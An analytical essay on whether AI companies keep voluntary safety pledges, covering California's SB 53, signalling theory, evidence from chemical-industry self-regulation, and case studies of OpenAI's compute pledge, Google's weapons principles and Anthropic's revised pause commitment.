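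A court might not accept that Anthropic's RSP is separate from its SB 53 framework. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and much of the RSP appears to fit that description. Anthropic could reply that the law requires "a" framework, and that it has clearly identified which document that is. Anthropic's reading is probably better, because the broader reading would penalise companies for writing down anything beyond the legal minimum.

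Even if Anthropic is right, it cannot lie about the RSP, because SB 53's ban on false statements covers everything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could drop a voluntary test without breaking SB 53, but it could not falsely claim to have run it.

### Does enforcement make companies promise less?

Under all three state laws, it is illegal for a company to promise 21 days of testing and allow only 20, but a company may avoid a violation by promising nothing specific. A cautious lawyer would therefore replace numbers with words such as "appropriate" and "generally". Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low minimum standard, since a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed.

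The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why companies have an incentive to write vague policies. Critics such as the Midas Project had a case because OpenAI's framework tied particular safeguards to a particular level of risk. If OpenAI had promised only to use whatever safeguards it thought suitable, they would have had much less to complain about.

However, the laws limit how far a company can weaken its policy. The policy has to address all ten subjects, and the company must publicly explain material changes. A company that deleted its testing period would have to publish a justification that its rivals, employees and customers could read. New York's office could ask for more detail, and an Illinois auditor might refuse to certify compliance with a rule too vague to test.

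The size of the penalty also affects which promises companies make and keep. A large developer is unlikely to abandon a useful promise to avoid a $1 million fine, though the embarrassment of a lawsuit might concern it more. But so small a fine also gives it little reason to delay a profitable launch. A higher penalty would make companies more likely to keep their existing promises, but also more cautious about making new ones, unless legislators also set minimum standards that apply whatever a company's policy says.

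Measuring the effect would require comparing the promises companies made before and after the laws took effect. The RSP changed considerably over that period, but Anthropic had other reasons to revise it, including competition and its experience with earlier versions. The laws probably make the documents they require vaguer than voluntary ones would be. This is a drawback, but a modest one if companies keep their more ambitious promises in separate policies and remain liable for lying about them.

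### Could Washington override the state laws?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it (preemption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have discouraged states from enforcing their own AI laws for years. That December, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but it directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

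The Federal Communications Commission had also suggested in September 2025 that it might use its own powers to override state AI laws. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed the idea (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). They do not object to federal rules in general, and in September 2026 Bonta joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately.

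By then Congress had not passed a law overriding the state rules. Such a law could make companies' promises more reliable if it replaced those rules with a federal duty to follow published frameworks, especially if it carried larger penalties. If it only blocked the state rules, the frameworks would become voluntary again, although companies could still face consumer or securities cases for lying about them.

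## Why would a company keep a promise that no court will enforce?

A company has a financial reason to keep an unenforceable promise if it expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking it. The loss comes from people who trust the company less and act on that, for example by resigning or voting for a stricter law. They can react only if they learn that the company broke its promise, so outsiders have more reason to rely on promises they can check.

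### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or breaking it. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. If Larkfield AI, the fictional developer from earlier sections, tells its cloud provider that it will need more chips in March, the provider can believe it, because Larkfield would gain nothing by lying. Safety promises are harder to believe, because careful and careless companies both want the public to think they are careful, and both can make the same promises.

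A careful company therefore has to do something that a careless one would not find worthwhile. Governments face the same problem when they threaten or reassure each other. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) described two ways for a leader to be believed. She can sink costs, by doing something expensive at the outset such as mobilising troops, or tie her hands, by arranging to suffer later if she does not follow through. His earlier article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), called these later penalties audience costs and argued that a leader who backs down from a public confrontation loses support at home, and loses more the longer the confrontation has gone on. A chief executive exposes herself to a similar penalty when she repeats a safety promise in interviews, testimony and job advertisements, because more people will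 remember it if she drops it.

Suppose Larkfield spends $50 million on a centre for testing its models. The spending is evidence that it intends to test them, since a company planning to skip the tests would be wasting its money. But once the centre is open, Larkfield may gain almost as much from skipping a test when a deadline is close as it would have without the centre. If it instead publishes the date on which testers receive each model, it spends almost nothing as long as it keeps its word, and anyone can embarrass it if it doesn't.

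In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this also makes war more likely because retreating becomes harder. An AI company that ties its hands similarly risks being stuck with a rule that turns out to be pointless, which is Amodei's objection to fixing rigid safety requirements in advance.

Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. The delay suggests that the company was willing to give up some time for safety, at least on that occasion, but it does not reduce what the company would lose by delaying again.

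Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added instalment costs, which the speaker pays over time, and reducible costs, which the speaker pays at the start but can partly recover later. In Quek's experiments, high costs of any of the four types could make a signal more credible, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low. Larkfield could try this by paying a deposit that it gets back once its testers confirm they had their 21 days.

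Audience costs may be smaller than the theory suggests. Political scientists who looked for them in international crises since 1945 found very few clear cases, partly because voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether their leader had been consistent. An AI company's customers might likewise care little that it dropped a safety promise if its new model is better.

### When does keeping the promise pay?

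Let *p* be the chance that people notice a broken promise, *L* the loss the company suffers if they do, and *G* what it gains by breaking the promise. On average, breaking it costs the company *p* times *L*, so keeping it pays when:

*pL > G*

To illustrate, suppose Larkfield has promised its testers 21 days with each model but could earn an extra $200 million by launching on day 12. If people found out, it would lose $1 billion through cancelled contracts, departing engineers and new regulation. Keeping the promise pays if the chance of detection is above 20% ($200 million divided by $1 billion). Now suppose a rival is about to launch a similar model, and the gain from going first rises to $2 billion. Breaking the promise would then pay even if Larkfield were certain to be caught, because it would lose only half of what it gained.

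Verification matters because it raises *p*, the chance of detection. If only a few engineers know when the testers got the model, *p* might be 10%, and Larkfield would expect to lose $100 million by breaking a promise that costs $200 million to keep. If the testing laboratory can publish the dates, *p* might rise to 90% and the expected loss to $900 million. The promise is then much safer to believe, even if Larkfield's managers are no more honest than before. Embedded evaluators, who would see a company's practices from inside, could do the same for promises about training and internal use.

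A vague promise lowers *p* even when outsiders have plenty of information. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, people who could not tell whether OpenAI had interpreted its own framework correctly had little reason to punish the company.

If a company gains more than it loses by breaking a promise, better checks won't help, and the gain or the loss has to change. A government can raise the loss with a fine, but California's maximum of $1 million per violation would add only 0.1% to Larkfield's $1 billion loss, not counting the effect of any publicity from the lawsuit. A government could also reduce the gain by making every developer wait the same 21 days, so that none could get ahead by cutting the wait short.

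The loss also depends on how much the company needs people to believe it in future. A developer that hopes to sell to hospitals for twenty years has a lot to lose if it is caught breaking a promise even once. If its executives think the next model will decide who dominates the market, they may care much less about their reputation five years from now.

Some executives will also keep a promise because they gave their word, or because they fear the accident it was meant to prevent. These motives can be included in the formula as a smaller gain from breaking the promise, but outsiders can't measure them. They matter most in companies whose leaders have enough control to act on them, as Anthropic's founders do because of their voting power.

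### Why rivals make promises conditional

Competition mostly affects *G*. Suppose a three-month pause would cost Larkfield $2 billion if its rivals carried on, because customers would switch to their newer models. Larkfield would lose only $1 billion by breaking its word, so it would have a financial reason to break an unconditional promise to pause, however closely people were watching.

A promise to pause only if rivals also pause is easier to keep. If all its rivals had stopped, Larkfield might gain just $200 million by carrying on, since they would resume training as soon as they noticed. That brings the required chance of detection back down to 20%. But the companies need a way to check on each other, because one that could train in secret for the full three months might gain far more.

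The weakness of conditional promises is that each company can wait for the others to go first, or claim that a rival's pause was not real. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. On thezvi's reading, its promises about pacing are now mostly conditional. These promises may be more believable than the old one, but they cover fewer of the situations in which the public would want a company to stop.

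### Who makes the company pay?

If an AI company breaks a promise, its employees can hurt it quickly by leaving, because AI companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, resigned and wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. He joined Anthropic later that month. But employees do not always side with the people trying to restrain a company. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as CEO.

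The best evidence that recruits influence AI companies is Amodei's account of how rivals take an interest in Anthropic's practices because they lose candidates to it. His account is plausible, but he runs the company that benefits, and he gives no numbers.

Customers have changed an AI company's behaviour. In the clearest example, OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and users complained so much that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. That case did not involve a broken safety promise, and users could see the change on their screens, whereas few would notice a shorter testing period. Customers can also punish a company for keeping to its public position, as the Department of War did with Anthropic.

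A letter from legislators is hard for a company to ignore, even though it carries no penalty, because legislators can hold hearings and write laws. In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman asking, among other things, whether OpenAI would honour its public commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research.

Journalists mostly help by making it more likely that a broken promise will be discovered. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreements had silenced some of the few people who would know if the company broke a promise. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements within about a week.

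Nobody has reliably estimated how much any of these episodes cost OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies still attract customers and investors, which suggests the losses have so far been small compared with the gains from building a leading model.

### The statement that 181 chief executives signed

Other industries have longer records of unenforceable promises. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, published a new statement on the purpose of a corporation. The 181 chief executives who signed it promised to lead their companies for the benefit of all "stakeholders", meaning employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. According to Fortune (2021), Reuters called the statement "a bombshell" and the Wall Street Journal saw "a major philosophical shift", but Luigi Zingales, a professor at the University of Chicago, called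 it "a marketing ploy with no real bite".

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) looked for evidence of what the signatories had expected. Boards normally vote on a major change of strategy, so they contacted 173 of the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said the chief executive had approved it and the board had not, and one said the board had approved it.

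Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the chief executives had not sought board approval because they did not expect the statement to change much. Two companies said so, explaining that they had signed to affirm what they were already doing. Nearly three-quarters of the companies did not reply, which weakens the result. But a company whose board had voted for the statement would have had good reason to mention it, so probably few of the companies that did not reply had held such a vote.

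The wording made the promise easy to keep. The signatories promised to pay employees "fairly" and to deal "fairly and ethically" with suppliers, so it is hard to say what would count as a breach. The Roundtable also maintained that all stakeholders' interests were inseparable in the long term, and if that were true, keeping the promise would never cost shareholders anything.

In a follow-up, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), the same two scholars read corporate documents of 128 US public companies whose leaders had joined the statement, from the two years after its publication. Most of the companies still had governance guidelines that put shareholders first. Shareholders had submitted more than forty proposals about carrying out the statement. Most of the companies that received them replied that joining the statement did not require the proposed changes, and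 none accepted that it required any.

These documents show the companies' formal rules but not how they treated people, and some companies may have raised wages or kept staff on without rewriting their guidelines. But when responding to shareholders, companies that had let the press call the statement a revolution described it much more modestly in securities filings and submissions to the SEC, where a misleading claim carries legal risk. Anyone assessing an AI company's pledge can compare the company's publicity with its filings in the same way, and can ask whether the board voted on the pledge.

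### The chemical industry's promise

American chemical companies had more at stake when they adopted Responsible Care in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes of practice. The codes required each company to set up procedures, such as a programme for reducing waste, but let it choose how much waste to cut. Each company assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive.

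In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that US factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

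Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme had made things worse, but more confident that it had not sped up members' progress. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report great improvement even if the programme had not caused it.

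Their main explanation was opportunism. A company could join for the better reputation and do little, because the association had never expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, added that the whole industry often bears the cost when self-regulation fails. In the Larkfield example, suppose the company were certain to be caught, but five companies shared the $1 billion loss equally. Larkfield would then lose only $200 million, exactly what it gained by breaking its promise.

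Later studies of the same programme found mixed results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants over the same years, found that membership reduced accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. Another statistical method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

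The formula may explain the difference. An explosion is hard to hide and can destroy a member's plant, so members have a lot to lose by neglecting safety. A gradual rise in emissions appears only in a government database, and controlling it may cost a member more than it gets back. If AI companies behave similarly, they will take more care to prevent a public failure than to keep promises about research or internal testing that nobody outside sees.

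### Did outside checks make the difference?

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, has a better record than Responsible Care. A facility has to review its environmental practices, write a plan for correcting problems and, to get full credit, pass an audit by an outside body. Setting up the system and the audit could cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, money the company can't recover.

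Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, compared 151 certified US facilities with more than 3,500 uncertified ones. After accounting for each facility's earlier record and the possibility that better-run facilities were more likely to seek certification, they found that certification reduced the share of time a facility spent breaking air pollution rules in 2000 and 2001 by nearly 8 percentage points, or just under two months in total. Their *Covenants with weak swords* (2005) found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than others did. Potoski and Prakash suspected that outside audits discouraged deliberate violations, but they had no direct evidence.

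Responsible Care became a test of that idea in 2005, when it began requiring its members to obtain certification from outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Confirming that a company has a waste programme may do little to reduce its waste, and raising the chance of detection achieves nothing if nobody punishes what the auditor finds. Outside evaluators at AI companies could have as little effect if they can check only that a procedure exists, or if their findings reach nobody with the power to act.

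The nuclear industry came closer to solving both problems. American power companies run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. King and Lenox report that the institute has twice shown its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one case. They cite research by Joseph Rees, who credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. There were also few nuclear operators, and regulation limited competition between them. Frontier AI has few companies too, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator can shut down a model the way the commission can shut down a reactor.

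Researchers could study the chemical industry only because the law made factories report their emissions every year. AI companies publish no comparable record of how long testers had each model or which planned safeguards the companies skipped. Outsiders who want to know how reliable these companies' promises are have to look for evidence of what happened to each one.

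## Do AI companies keep their voluntary commitments?

AI companies have carried out many of their voluntary commitments at least in part, but they have also weakened or dropped some of the most demanding ones. Outsiders often cannot tell what happened to the rest. The evidence comes from researchers who scored many companies and from the histories of individual promises.

### Scoring sixteen companies against their pledge

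The most thorough test covers the commitments that companies made to the White House under President Biden. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that joined. Seven joined in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the pledge. The promise to secure model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled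 the rest.

The companies' mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
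| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Secure model weights | 17% |

The 17% average for securing model weights includes a zero for Palantir, a data analysis company. Elsewhere, the paper gives Palantir full marks on this measure, which would raise the average to 23%, still the lowest of the eight commitments.

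A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the others without disclosing it. A company may also have good reason to say little about how it protects its model weights, because the details could help a thief. Some zeros reflect pledges that fit the company poorly, since several signatories do little model development and have few weights to protect. Apple had only five months between joining and the cut-off date.

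Secrecy is less likely to explain the low score on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. A company that offers such rewards wants people to know about them, so if researchers can't find the offer, it probably doesn't exist or doesn't work well.

A high score is also hard to interpret. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to tell customers anyway. Fourteen got full points for marking AI-generated audio and images, but eight did not make models that produce either, and most of those eight got the points automatically. Where the pledge was vague, Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

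Even a company that did everything on the list might have done so without the pledge. To measure the pledge's effect, researchers would need to know what companies did before joining, or compare them with similar companies that never joined, as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry. The companies that joined in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were a better fit for the commitments.

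They recommended that companies report publicly, for example six months after making a pledge, on what they had done to carry it out and whether this changed their existing practice. They praised Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its commitments to its actions. Outsiders can use such a page to see what to check, though it is still the company's own account.

### A newer assessment, from July 2026

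The newest comparable assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on a scale up to 4.3. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

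The experts graded overall safety practices, so a company could get a low grade for promising little, even if it had broken no promises. But they also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. OpenAI's updated framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do.

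Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers can add the safety controls they need. These are reasons to be cautious about the grades, but they matter less for the finding on pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of the companies' published frameworks.

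### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

The pledge is less precise than its number and time limit suggest. The words "to date" fixed the total at the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units and that OpenAI had 1,000 units by 2027. It could keep the promise by giving the work 20 units over four years, which would be 2% of the 2027 total. It could also leave most of that until the final year.

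The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. That month Fortune reported, citing six people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

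That summer, after five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the commitment, Altman wrote that it was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company. OpenAI told the senators that it had never meant the promise for one team alone.

This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which described the new team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models safer. Under Altman's version, routine safety work on ChatGPT could count towards the 20%. But his version may also promise more computing power, because it doesn't limit the total to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Outsiders would need to know how much computing power OpenAI has and what it counts as safety work to check either version. The original four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI can say that it still has time.

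### Google's promise on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. That June the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms.

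The Future of Life Institute includes Google DeepMind among the companies that once banned military applications, but Google's promise was narrower. Pichai wrote that Google would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training, and that it would adapt its approach as it learned more.

The wording made it difficult to tell whether Google was keeping the promise. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Some Google employees objected that the technology could help Israel's armed forces. Google replied that the contract was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services. A general-purpose cloud service doesn't have injury as its "principal purpose", even if an army uses it, so critics could have been right about the danger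 without being able to show that Google had broken the promise.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They argued that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but does not rule out weapons or surveillance.

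Google published the new principles, but its post did not specify what they omitted. Readers learned that mainly from journalists who had compared the two versions. That July the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million. The contract would not necessarily have broken the 2018 promise, which allowed many kinds of military work. But an employee who had joined Google because of that promise could no longer cite it when objecting to a weapons project.

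### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google did not publish a model card, the document in which developers normally describe a model's safety tests and limitations. It said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

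Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release, when developers could already pay to use the model. The card did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, and outside experts complained that they could not tell from it how dangerous the model might be. Google published more detail later.

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, Google promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and to be open with the public about how it did so. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking those commitments. Google answered that it was honouring them and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

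Google had a defence because the Seoul text sets no date for publishing test results and allows companies to withhold some sensitive information. The argument that the release was experimental is less convincing. It would make sense for a trial with a few hundred testers, but a model that anyone can use exposes the public to the same risks whether or not the company calls it experimental. People who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in those three weeks had to rely on Google's assurance that it was safe.

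California has since removed the ambiguity about timing for models covered by SB 53. A developer must now publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the day it deploys the model.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set out AI Safety Levels, each requiring certain safeguards for models of a given capability. When Anthropic introduced the policy in September 2023, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, also describes the first version as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching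 the next level.

Anthropic changed the policy several times before it removed that promise, and recorded its reasons in a changelog. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum time between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that its third security level did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it activated that level for a new model, Claude Opus 4. The changelog gives a reason for excluding insiders, but the timing suggests that changing the standard may have been easier than meeting it.

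Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to reinforce what had worked and improve what had not. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations in its April revision that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| Version | What it says about pausing | Whether this depends on competitors |
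| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Anthropic must pause if its safeguards fall behind its models | No, except in an extreme emergency |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic promises delays only in certain scenarios | Yes |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic "will delay" in two scenarios and "would strongly consider pausing" in others | Yes for the promise, no for the statement that it would consider pausing |

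Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

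### What version 3.4 requires

The two promises to delay in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy apply only to "highly capable" models, and the threshold is high. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also qualifies if AI is advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

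If Anthropic builds such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This requirement lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can contain the risk, Anthropic must at least match their safety measures, and delay until it does. But neither promise applies if a careless competitor is three months behind, which is also when the original promise would have hurt Anthropic the most.

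Anthropic's third promise is to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safety measure if it is significantly better and Anthropic could copy it at a similar cost. Anthropic does not commit to delaying anything in that case.

In April, Anthropic added a statement that it might pause even when none of these scenarios applies. Anthropic explained on its policy updates page that it had always been free to do this and was only clarifying the point. Every company has that freedom, so the statement gives outsiders little to hold Anthropic to.

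Anthropic's policy makes it harder for the company to use competitors as an excuse. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. In the report, the company must also compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors.

But the Trust has less say over the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The board could therefore remove the requirement for the Trust's approval even if the Trust objected, although the Trust elects most of the directors and could eventually replace them. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list what has changed.

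### A broken promise or an open amendment?

On the day of the change, a member of Anthropic's staff defended it in a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the staff member accepted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

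A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which was also posted on the website LessWrong, rejected this account. The commenter said Anthropic employees had told them that the policy would change as the company learned more, but never that it depended on other companies adopting something similar. The commenter argued that if this had been the commitment all along, Anthropic could have written it into the policy.

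The earlier versions of the policy give each side some support. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI development threatening an imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. So someone who joined Anthropic in early 2024 because of the promise has a stronger complaint than someone who joined for the same reason a year later.

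Amodei's public remarks also made the policy sound firmer than it was. Before version 3.0, he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that "our commitments have held up pretty well" and contrasted this with some other companies' behaviour. Version 3.0 soon made the best-known commitment depend on those companies, which a listener would have had little reason to expect.

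As far as the public record shows, Anthropic did not break the promise in the strict sense. There is no public evidence that its models became too capable for its safeguards while the promise was in force and that it continued anyway. It also followed its published procedure for changing the policy and announced the change. But a promise to pause is useful mainly because it still applies when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic removed this one because pausing might someday do so. People who relied on the promise as a limit on competition lost that limit, even though the company followed its own rules.

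Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were more critical, and one said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the retreat. The criticism of the example Anthropic set is fair, but Anthropic did not start the trend. In April 2025 OpenAI had already said that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

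### A limit that Anthropic kept

In its dispute with the Department of War, Anthropic kept its last two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and as a result lost the contract and was designated a supply chain risk. It could have avoided both consequences by dropping the restrictions, so its refusal is much better evidence of its intentions than an untested promise.

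A company can refuse to sign a contract without its restrictions and still be unable to check whether the customer follows them. Anthropic had trouble seeing how its customer used Claude. According to the Future of Life Institute, when Amodei was asked about Claude's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

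Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by about six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. If so, Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. The delay is evidence that the company was willing to put safety first, but it isn't evidence that the company keeps its promises, because it had not publicly promised to wait.

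### Four kinds of outcome

When a company appears not to have kept a promise, critics often call it a broken promise, but there are several different possibilities.

| Outcome | What happened | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach | The promise was clear and in force, and the company did not do what it had promised | Mistral and Z.ai had not published safety frameworks by June 2026 |
| Quiet lapse | The company stopped or delayed without withdrawing the promise | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card |
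| Open amendment | The company publicly changed the promise before acting against it | Anthropic removed its commitment to pause |
| Unverifiable performance | Outsiders cannot tell whether the company did what it promised | OpenAI's 20% of computing power |

Clear breaches are rare because few promises have a deadline and a result that the public can see. The Seoul commitments are an exception. Wang and colleagues list 16 original signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. All 16 promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. More than a year after that deadline, the Future of Life Institute found that neither Mistral nor Zhipu had published one. Mistral argues that customers can add their own safety controls. That does not explain why the company made the promise and then missed the deadline, though it might have been a reason not to make the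 promise.

A quiet lapse is harder to prove because the company can usually say that it still intends to act. Sometimes it does act, as Google did when it eventually published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outsiders can prevent some lapses by asking for a deadline when the company makes the promise and following up when the deadline arrives.

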